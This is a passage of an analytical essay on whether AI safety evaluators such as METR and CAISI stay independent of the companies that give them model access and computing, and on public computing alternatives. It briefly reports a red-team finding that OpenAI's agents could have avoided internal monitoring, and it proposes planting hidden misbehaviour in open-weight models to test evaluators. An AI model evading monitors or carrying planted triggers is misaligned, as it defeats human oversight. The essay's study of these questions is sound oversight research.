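If a company withdraws without public disclosure, the whole industry could look safer than it is. Suppose five companies had joined, and the one with the weakest safeguards had left after reading its private report. METR would have published its findings on the other four, and readers would have taken them as representative of the leading developers. There is no sign that this happened, but readers can't rule it out. Patients who drop out of medical trials cause a similar problem, so journals expect researchers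 to report how many did.

METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design and some judgement calls. This reliance was one reason METR offered the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. Sometimes it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR said it still stood by its claims and conclusions, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

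A commenter on METR's Substack took this to mean that METR had held back unflattering claims to preserve its relationships. METR's wording is narrower, and a careful editor would cut a weak and irrelevant claim from any report. But METR didn't say whether it was equally strict with weak claims that flattered a company. If it wasn't, the report could lean towards the companies even if every sentence in it was true.

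Leaving out comparisons had a clearer downside. A regulator would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards, and a company that ranked last would be under pressure to improve. But the companies took part voluntarily, and some might have refused if they had expected a ranking.

METR attributed its concessions to its relationships with the companies, not to free tokens, so public computing wouldn't have made them unnecessary.

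### METR's criticism of Anthropic and OpenAI

METR has also published a good deal of criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the evidence didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model.

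Anthropic planned to revise its report in response to METR's review. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, explained how the two differed, and recommended the original. This let readers see what had changed after the company responded, which is not usually possible.

METR worked inside OpenAI twice that summer. Three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which followed a security incident involving OpenAI's agents. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text said otherwise.

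The other project tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents, and they interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They found several ways agents could have avoided monitoring.

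The exercise ended on 11 August, and METR published its account ten weeks later, on 22 October. In the meantime, OpenAI had a 61-page internal report to work from. By the time of publication, OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its safeguards in production, though METR hadn't checked, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). Security researchers often give companies time to make repairs, so the delay is weak evidence of influence. But it let OpenAI respond to the findings by saying it had already dealt with them.

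METR criticised Anthropic again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could make part of this criticism only because it had read the private version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

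METR's dependence on Anthropic and OpenAI didn't stop it from criticising them. Anthropic didn't cut METR off after the critical review in May, and five months later it announced that METR staff would have access much like its own employees'. If METR learned from this that it will rarely lose access for criticising a company, it has less reason to hold back criticism.

Still, in both reviews of Anthropic, METR faulted the company's argument or its disclosure but accepted its conclusion that the risk was low. That conclusion may have been right. Finding a model too dangerous to release would be a harder test of METR's independence, because acting on that finding would cost the company much more.

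METR also publishes more about some companies than others. For 2026, its updates page lists six assessments of Anthropic alone, two of OpenAI alone, and none of Google or Meta alone. The public therefore reads most about flaws at the companies that give METR access, and could wrongly conclude that these companies are the least safe. A company that shares less may avoid such publicity.

### Conclusions without the evidence

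Anthropic had more control over what METR could show readers than over what METR concluded. In METR's November assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and couldn't discuss.

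According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models gave a figure of 1.9, but including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. Because the estimate was so uncertain, it matters that readers can't see most of the evidence that led METR to settle on two.

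It is unclear whether Anthropic would have preferred a high or a low figure, because a high one raises alarm about safety but may also impress investors and recruits. The redactions therefore don't show that Anthropic was trying to steer METR towards a particular figure.

Earlier redactions were smaller. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato, a METR researcher, listed the omissions in an online discussion: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of these had affected METR's conclusions. Since then, METR has gained access to much more sensitive information, such as internal data on computing and staffing. Deeper access probably makes METR's conclusions more accurate, but it can mean readers see less of the supporting evidence.

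In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an outsider could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Investors can use a financial auditor's opinion without seeing the client's accounts because auditors follow common standards. AI evaluators have no such standards, so their readers have a greater need to see the evidence.

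Readers may also know little about an evaluator's relationship with the company. METR's confidentiality policy (2026) sorts information into six levels and covers METR's funding and relationships with AI companies as well as unreleased models. Some secrecy is necessary, since even the date of an evaluation can reveal when a company plans to launch a model.

AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of AI companies, tested Google's Gemini on encrypted prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Google couldn't read the prompts, so it couldn't prepare the model for them. AVERI alone graded the answers, but it gave the results to Google in confidence, and no safety score for Gemini was published. An evaluator can therefore run a test with full independence and still tell the public almost nothing about the result.

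### Disputes over two AI rankings

FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, shows how a company can influence what an evaluator discloses without changing a score. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with under 2% for earlier models. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper the same day.

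Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025, after one contributor complained publicly, Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose it sooner. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch was preparing a separate set whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see.

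Epoch later tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public and reported a score of about 10%. OpenAI had reported a higher score, but it had used a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, and an earlier set of problems, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. Still, Epoch published a result that embarrassed its funder. The money seems to have affected what Epoch told its readers and contributors about the test, but there is no sign that it affected how Epoch marked the answers.

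Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking now run by the company LMArena, raised a different concern. Users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from their game results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

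"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The site also showed some companies' models to users far more often, which gave those companies more data on what users like. The paper estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

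Choosing the best of many versions can raise a score by luck alone. If a company submits 27 equally good versions, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points above the true value. Errors of this size are realistic, since Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and got ratings 17 points apart. More votes after release would gradually correct the error, but the company would already have received publicity for the inflated rating.

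The extra data may have mattered more. When Singh and colleagues added Arena data to a model's training, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company with a large share of the data could therefore tune its models to rank higher, whether or not they improved at anything else.

LMArena disputed several of the figures and said that any developer could ask to test private versions. The study also had a conflict of interest, because many of its authors worked at Cohere, which builds models that compete on the site. Its findings don't show why the site treated companies unequally. A ranking site needs popular models to attract users, so it has a reason to please the companies that supply them, even if they pay it nothing. An evaluator that wants access to the most advanced models has a similar reason to please their developers.

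### Pollution audits and drug trials

The strongest experimental evidence that an auditor's dependence can distort its reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law requires many factories to hire private firms to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with 473 factories. The 240 factories in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

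For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report that a factory met the limit when it didn't. Some audit firms worked in both groups and were more truthful in the reformed one, so differences in honesty between firms don't fully explain the result. Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution.

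This applies partly to AI. Like a factory in the control group, Anthropic chooses its evaluators and can stop working with them. But the auditors in Gujarat also earned their living from the factories' fees, while METR takes no payment for its assessments. METR also publishes under its own name and would lose much of its influence if outsiders caught it lying. The researchers changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and how their work was checked all at once, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed. Free tokens might therefore have a much smaller effect than the auditors' fees did, or none.

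Medical research has more studies on this question, but they provide weaker evidence of cause. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%). If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

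Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions, and their conclusions matched their results less often. A similar mismatch could arise in AI evaluation if a reassuring summary accompanied worrying data. Redacting the data would make the mismatch hard to spot, because readers couldn't check the summary against it.

The sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks of research quality, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The bias may therefore come from choices that these checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of its rival. An AI evaluator makes similar choices when it picks the tasks, the number of attempts and the score that counts as dangerous. But some of the difference in results may not be bias, since companies have reason to pay for trials of drugs they think most likely to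 work.

### Company access in social media research

Meta's research project on the 2020 US election is a closer parallel to model access, because the outside academics took no money from the company but needed its data and the ability to change what users saw on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics had the final say over the papers.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but advised against using the project as a model for others. Meta knew far more about its own systems than the academics did, so it strongly influenced which questions they thought to ask.

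A later dispute over one of the experiments shows how this can matter. The researchers had given some Facebook users a feed with the newest posts first, to test the effect of the usual algorithm, and found little effect on political attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in a comment in *Science* that Facebook had temporarily changed its usual algorithm around the election, and that the share of misinformation in what users saw had fallen by about 24%. The experiment had therefore compared the newest-first feed with an algorithmic feed that contained less misinformation than usual.

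An AI developer has the same kind of control. It chooses which version of a model an evaluator sees and when, and it can change the model or its safeguards afterwards, so even an honest evaluator could mislead the public about the product people end up using.

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) searched public records for past funding, collaboration or employment ties between researchers and companies. They found such ties in half of the social media research in top journals, and most were undisclosed. Research with ties was less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect which researchers seek company partners, since a psychologist who studies individual users may have more use for a platform's help than one of its critics does.

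Comparable studies of AI research mostly measure which topics get attention. Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from leading AI companies and universities. The companies increasingly studied how to align and test models before release, and gave less attention to problems in use, such as bias. This shows which questions companies prefer to study, but not whether outsiders who receive free tokens choose the same ones.

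Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) compared about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias*. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding. Other researchers paid more attention to work that companies supported, though companies may have picked better projects.

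Companies can also change which methods a field uses without changing any researcher's views. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) models a field in which honest researchers use different methods and a company funds those whose methods tend to favour its product. The funded researchers publish more and train more students, so their methods spread. The paper's example is research on drugs for irregular heartbeats. Companies supported researchers who measured whether the drugs made the heartbeat regular, and a later trial found that some of these drugs increased deaths.

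The same could happen with access to AI models. Suppose 50 lenient and 50 strict evaluators start with access, and each year companies renew it for 95% of the lenient ones and 80% of the strict ones. After five years, about 39 lenient and 16 strict evaluators remain, so the lenient share has risen from 50% to 70% although no evaluator has softened their reports. A study that compared each evaluator's reports over time would miss this effect.

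### What a direct test would need

Nobody appears to have run a trial like Gujarat's on AI evaluators. The main obstacle is that researchers would need to know the right answer. In Gujarat, an engineer could measure the pollution again, but no instrument measures the risk from a new model. Researchers could instead plant flaws, for example by training an open-weight model to misbehave in rare situations, or by adding errors like the miscounted survey answer that METR caught to a company's safety report.

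The test would also have to vary the source of tokens separately from whether access is guaranteed. Half of the evaluators, chosen at random, would get their tokens from the developer and the other half from a public fund. In each half, some would have guaranteed access to the developer's models for several years, while the developer could end the others' access at any time. Readers who didn't know an evaluator's group would then count the planted flaws it reported and rate how serious it said they were. If public tokens improved reporting only among evaluators with guaranteed access, that would show paying for computing isn't enough to improve reporting.

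The number of evaluations needed to detect an effect of dependence depends on the size of the effect. If dependence cut the share of evaluators who reported a flaw from 59% to 7%, the same gap as between true and reported violations in Gujarat, about 12 evaluations in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If it cut the share from 60% to 45%, each group would need about 170. METR lists only 15 evaluation reports since 2023, so a test of a moderate effect would have to use much shorter exercises, perhaps a day's review of a prepared file. Reviewers in such an exercise might worry less about future access than an organisation whose work depends on it.

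A developer would also have to agree to work with randomly selected evaluators. One that agreed would probably be unusually open to criticism, so the test could underestimate the effect at other companies.

Evaluators could collect some evidence without an experiment. Before a company saw a report, the evaluator could give the draft to an outsider who takes nothing from AI companies, along with a list of the projects it had considered and dropped. The outsider could later publish how many findings the company's review had removed or softened, much as METR let readers compare the two versions of its May review. This wouldn't reveal what the evaluator had chosen to leave out of the first draft, though the list of dropped projects might give some clues.

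## Publicly owned computing as a replacement

A government that wants researchers to rely less on donated chips can buy machines, rent them, or share the cost with companies, states or universities. Who controls the machines depends on which option it chooses.

| Design | Who owns the machines | Who decides who uses them | US example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supercomputer | A government agency | The agency and the laboratory that runs the machine | Polaris at Argonne National Laboratory |
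| Public money spent on commercial clouds | Cloud companies | The public body with the budget, within the companies' terms | CloudBank, an NSF-funded service that buys cloud time for researchers |
| Machines financed jointly with companies | Depends on the contract | The government and the companies, each for its own share | Energy Department machines with Nvidia, Oracle and AMD |
| State or university consortium | The consortium or its members | The members | New York's Empire AI |

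Owning its computing hardware gives a government the most protection from its suppliers. A chip maker can't take back chips it has sold, though it can still raise its prices for software and repairs. A cloud company can refuse to renew a contract, but a public body that pays in cash can take its money to another company, which a researcher with donated credits can't do.

Britain and the European Union have also paid for large public machines, including Isambard-AI in Bristol and JUPITER in Jülich, Germany.

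### The 2023 plan and the CREATE AI Act

NAIRR began as a proposal for a much larger programme than the pilot. In January 2023, a task force set up under an act of Congress published a plan that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources, in three rounds of $750 million, two years apart. The organisation running NAIRR would get $55 million to $65 million a year. The plan combined publicly owned supercomputers with computing rented from commercial clouds.

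The plan's average cost was about $433 million a year. Company pledges to the NAIRR pilot had a total stated value of $57 million, an amount the government would have spent in about seven weeks at that rate.

Congress has never passed a law to establish NAIRR permanently. The main proposal is the CREATE AI Act, which members of the House first introduced in 2023. The House Science Committee approved it in September 2024, Axios (2024) reported, but that Congress ended without passing it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in March 2025. Their new version was meant to reduce the government's costs by inviting companies to help, according to Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025).

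The committee approved an amended version by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. LegiScan's *US HB2385* showed no further action on the bill as of early September. The Senate version, the *CREATE AI Act* (2026), went to the Commerce Committee in April. If neither becomes law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

Neither the Senate nor the House version of the act authorises a specific sum for NAIRR. The Senate bill would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year. The House version, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), would require it only if NSF's director judged the pilot successful. Both versions provide for in-kind contributions, and the House version would require the director to look for partners who could help supply them. The act could therefore make NAIRR permanent but leave it as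 dependent on donations as the pilot was.

The act would still help some evaluators. Both versions would open NAIRR to researchers at US nonprofit institutions, which would probably include METR. They would also open it to federal employees who need it for their work, so CAISI's staff could apply for computing without asking a company for credits. UK AISI couldn't apply, because users must be in the United States or work for an eligible US body.

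The House version would require NSF to publish the categories of NAIRR's resources and of their sources, but not how much each company gave. NSF could therefore comply by listing "industry" as a source, and readers wouldn't know whether one company supplied most of the donated chips.

Supporters of the CREATE AI Act mainly want to widen access to computing. MacKenzie's *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the act as a way to give students, researchers and small businesses tools they otherwise lack. Donated chips can widen access as well as purchased ones, but they leave researchers dependent on the donor.

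### The operations centre and the regional hubs

NSF has begun to make NAIRR permanent without waiting for Congress. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). In September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will run a single website for NAIRR, train and support users, and coordinate the companies, agencies and universities that supply computing (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*).

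The award averages $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force wanted for NAIRR's operating organisation. It pays for operations and coordination but not for buying infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. If Nvidia stopped donating chips, the centre couldn't use this money to buy replacements. NSF says the centre will strengthen NAIRR's partnership with private suppliers, so NSF doesn't intend to replace those suppliers.

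NSF pays for some machines separately. The Texas centre leads NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility, and the centre's director, Dan Stanzione, expects the facility to provide the computing that NAIRR users need for the largest projects. NAIRR will therefore probably continue to combine public machines with company gifts. How much a safety researcher relies on donors will depend on which machine NAIRR assigns to the project.

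In August 2026, NSF also announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. It will support up to ten hubs at first, each a consortium of universities, state and local governments, companies and philanthropies. If NSF funded ten equally, each would get $10 million. NSF will spend its share on coordination, technical staff and teaching, while the hubs' members and supporters raise the money for computing. Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, describes NSF's role as bringing partners together rather than funding infrastructure outright.

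According to NSF, the companies that intend to support participants include Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell. Under NSF's announcement, a hub could use their support to build a machine that its members own, or it could accept credits that expire. Members that owned the machine would need the companies again only to repair, expand or replace it, while members that relied on credits would have to ask for more each time the credits ran out.

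The hubs are good value for NSF if the partners provide computing they wouldn't otherwise have shared. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues that regional partners together can pay for more than any federal programme could. But wealthy states and universities can raise money more easily, so the programme may do least for the regions that most need computing. A donor that provides most of a hub's machines could also have more influence there than it would over a national programme with dozens of suppliers.

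### CalCompute and Empire AI

California and New York have both chosen consortia, but New York has made much more progress. California's plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, is part of SB 53, an AI safety law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law calls for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", preferably within the University of California, with staff to run it and help researchers use it.

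The law doesn't pay for any of this. Its CalCompute provisions take effect only when the legislature funds them, according to the copy on CounselStack. The law first creates a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, estimate its cost and recommend who should use it. Four members would come from universities and national laboratories, three from labour organisations and three from public-interest groups, and the other four would be technical experts. No seat is reserved for a company, though a technical expert could work for one.

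In May 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, was still asking for that money and looking for people to nominate. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* showed no filing as of August. Even if the consortium submits its report on time, California would have only a design, because the consortium then dissolves and lawmakers would still have to fund construction.

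If the University of California hosts CalCompute, it may accept private donations for the cluster. Donations could speed up construction, but they could also bring back the dependence that public ownership should reduce. A gift of money or chips at the start would give a donor less continuing influence than yearly credits. The law requires the consortium to describe any partnerships it proposes with technology companies, so lawmakers could check the terms before funding CalCompute.

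Some California colleges are setting up their own data centres and designing AI products to compete with ChatGPT, according to Echelman (2026) in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*. The University of California and the state's community colleges are discussing expanding these alternatives while they continue to work with commercial providers. Colleges can also pool equipment they already own. *Reimagining Supercomputing with the Distributed Bring-Your-Own-Resources Model*, from the state's research network, CENIC, describes a system to which institutions contribute equipment instead of paying for one large centre.

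New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the $400 million-plus Empire AI project in January 2024, with the state providing up to $275 million. The rest would come from universities and private donors, including the Simons Foundation and Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg. The founding members included Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the state's two public university systems. After more institutions joined in 2025, planned funding passed $500 million.

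Empire AI's first machine, Alpha, began operating at the University at Buffalo in 2024, and the consortium chose newer Nvidia chips for a larger one called Beta. The consortium's private money came mainly from philanthropists and universities, not AI developers. A researcher using its machines who criticised OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore have little reason to fear losing computing time. However, both machines use Nvidia chips, and researchers outside the member institutions can't count on access.

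### Energy Department machines shared with companies

In October 2025, the Department of Energy announced much larger machines that it would build with companies. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, Nvidia and Oracle would help build Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise would work on two machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, first Lux, with Oracle, and later Discovery. AMD valued the Oak Ridge projects at about $1 billion in public and private money.

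A department official told Reuters at the time that the department would host the Oak Ridge computers, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. The announcements didn't say how much computing power each side would get. The split matters more than the computer's size, since a public laboratory with a small share of a huge computer may have less computing power than one that owns a smaller computer.

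This design gets machines built quickly because the government doesn't have to find all the money first. It also makes the companies long-term partners that have their own uses for the chips. Oracle rents a very large amount of computing to OpenAI, so it has a stronger interest in one developer's success than most chip sellers do. If Oracle owned part of a machine, a public evaluator testing OpenAI's models there would need a contract that protected the evaluator's share of the time and kept its work private.

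Even a small share would be valuable for oversight. One per cent of Equinox is 100 chips, which could provide 876,000 GPU-hours a year. That is nearly as much as Voltage Park's one-time donation of a million GPU-hours to NAIRR, and the chips are newer. The department could reserve one per cent for safety research with little effect on its scientific work.

The Department of Energy has its own machines but still uses company credits. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Microsoft committed $60 million to the mission, including $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years.

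### Buying or renting a 1,000-chip cluster

Whether buying or renting chips is cheaper depends mostly on how much of the time researchers use them. For example, a public body might want 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for five years. Voltage Park spent about $500 million on 24,000 H100s in 2023, or roughly $20,800 each. If servers, networking, storage and installation bring the full price to $40,000 per chip, the public body's cluster would cost $40 million.

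The owner also has to pay to run the cluster. Electricity would cost $5.7 million over five years if the machines were always on, assuming 1.3 kilowatts per chip and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, as in the earlier estimate for Voltage Park's gift. Staff and repairs, at an assumed $3 million a year, would add $15 million. The total is about $61 million, however much researchers use the machines.

The table uses two rental prices per GPU-hour, the $4.11 at which Nvidia valued its NAIRR gift and the hypothetical market price of $2.50 from the same discussion.

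| Share of available hours used | GPU-hours used over five years | Cost per used hour if owned | Total rent at $4.11 | Total rent at $2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 35.0 million | $1.73 | $144 million | $88 million |
| 50% | 21.9 million | $2.77 | $90 million | $55 million |
| 30% | 13.1 million | $4.62 | $54 million | $33 million |

Buying is cheaper than renting if researchers use the cluster for more than about 34% of the available hours, assuming the higher rental price of $4.11, or 55% assuming the lower one. A national programme with a long queue of projects could easily exceed both thresholds, but an evaluator that gets new models for ten days at a time might not. If it used the whole cluster for ten days a month and left it idle otherwise, it would use 33% of the hours, and renting would cost slightly less even at the higher price.

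The result also depends on how long the chips remain useful. If researchers stopped using them after three years, the total cost would fall only to about $52 million, because the purchase price would stay the same. At 80% use, each hour would then cost $2.49, almost exactly the lower rental price. Falling rental prices would also make owning less advantageous. If the rental price started at $4.11 and fell by 20% a year, an owner who kept the chips for five years would need to use them for about half the available hours to break even.

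*Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King, Wald and Wan, 2021), a Stanford University blueprint, found a much larger advantage for ownership. It estimated that renting chips from AWS would cost 7.5 times as much over five years as building a machine like Summit, a government supercomputer, if researchers used the machine constantly, and 2.8 times as much if demand fluctuated. In the example here, renting at $4.11 would cost about three times as much as owning, even at full use.

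The two calculations use different chips and prices, so they shouldn't match exactly. More companies now rent out AI chips, which has probably narrowed the gap. The Stanford estimate still helps explain why academics wanted a public machine, but a government planning one now should get new quotes.

The example also shows why small testing bodies can't each own a cluster. The cost averages $12 million a year, more than CAISSI's entire budget. METR's $71 million in commitments would cover the full cost but leave only $10 million for everything else. Both would do better with time on a shared public machine, or with cash to rent chips when they need them.

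### What public machines can and can't replace

Publicly owned computers would help most with research on open-weight models, where they would remove almost all of a donor's leverage. A university team would still need staff and a fair chance of getting time on them.

Critics object that the public money would go to the same companies. In 2021, the research organisations AI Now Institute and Data & Society argued that a national research resource could strengthen the largest technology companies if it paid for their infrastructure. In the example above, more than half of the purchase price goes to Nvidia. Public money spent on commercial clouds would go to companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models.

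This objection is strong if the aim is to reduce the companies' market power, but weaker if the aim is to protect evaluators. Nvidia gains revenue when a university buys its chips, but it loses the power to stop the university from using them. A cloud company that rents out computing for cash keeps more power over the user than a seller of chips does, but less than a donor does. A government that also wanted to weaken the companies' market position could buy from several chip makers, though adapting software would take extra work.

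Hardware also ages quickly. The Department of Energy pledged time on Summit to NAIRR in January 2024 and retired the machine that November, six years after it opened. Older chips can still run small models and many routine experiments, but a team studying the newest open-weight models may need more memory than those chips have. The task force proposed buying new resources every two years to address this. A state that buys a machine without budgeting to replace it may be asking for donations again within a few years.

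The most important limit is still that a public computer can't run a closed model without its weights, though a developer can choose to supply them. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. This shows that a closed model can run on a government machine, but scientists there were using it for their research, not to judge whether it was safe to release.

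Evaluators could benefit from a similar arrangement. If a model's weights were on a government machine, the developer couldn't see an evaluator's questions or cut a test short. But the developer would take on a serious risk, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model anywhere. The attack on METR's systems in May 2026 shows why a developer might trust only a few heavily guarded laboratories with the weights, and most nonprofit evaluators don't work in one.

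### Political control of public evaluators

Under public ownership, a government rather than a company decides whether researchers get computing. In 2025, the Trump administration proposed cutting NSF's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut, but researchers who depended on NSF for computing had as much reason to worry as those whose company credits were about to expire. CalCompute has a similar problem, because lawmakers created it but then did not fund it.

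Political control can affect who leads a testing body and what the public is told about its work, as it has at CAISI. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he began leading the centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May, the Commerce Department took a section about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website without explanation.

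In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and the centre still wasn't publishing in November.

In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to a White House official who spoke to The Information. Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American testers had finished with them.

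On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. AP cited two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Critics feared the White House might change or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

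Some evidence supports the more favourable view. The White House official told The Information that the centre had trouble coordinating with decision-makers through the Commerce Department. A senior department official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in April to help manage the centre. A testing body that can brief the president's advisers directly may act faster on a dangerous finding than one deep within a large department.

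None of these reports shows that anyone changed a test result, but the pause in publication kept the centre's findings from the public. The pause happened without any company withdrawing credits or computing. More computing wouldn't have prevented it, because the officials who imposed it controlled the centre's staff and publications.

Governments can partly shield publicly owned computing from political control. A university consortium with state money, such as Empire AI, doesn't answer to the White House, and the House version of the CREATE AI Act would let NSF appoint a nongovernmental organisation to run NAIRR. But NSF would still oversee it, and neither version of the act gives NAIRR's users an explicit right to publish findings without the government's approval.

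## Fees, paid access and fixed terms as alternatives to gifts

Evaluators could rely less on gifts even if AI companies kept the machines and models. Someone other than the companies could pay for the tokens, choose the evaluator or set the terms of access. Paid usage can replace donated credits, but securing privileged access requires binding terms or a law.

### Buying tokens at ordinary prices

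Governments could give evaluators money to buy tokens as ordinary customers. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, likewise buys its test cars and appliances from dealers and shops instead of accepting free samples, so its testers owe the manufacturers nothing and get the same products as the public.

A public body could also buy tokens in bulk through a cloud host and share them among evaluators, much as CloudBank buys cloud time for researchers. If the host didn't pass on the evaluators' names, a developer would find it harder to single out a critic. The developer could still suspend the account for breaking its terms of service.

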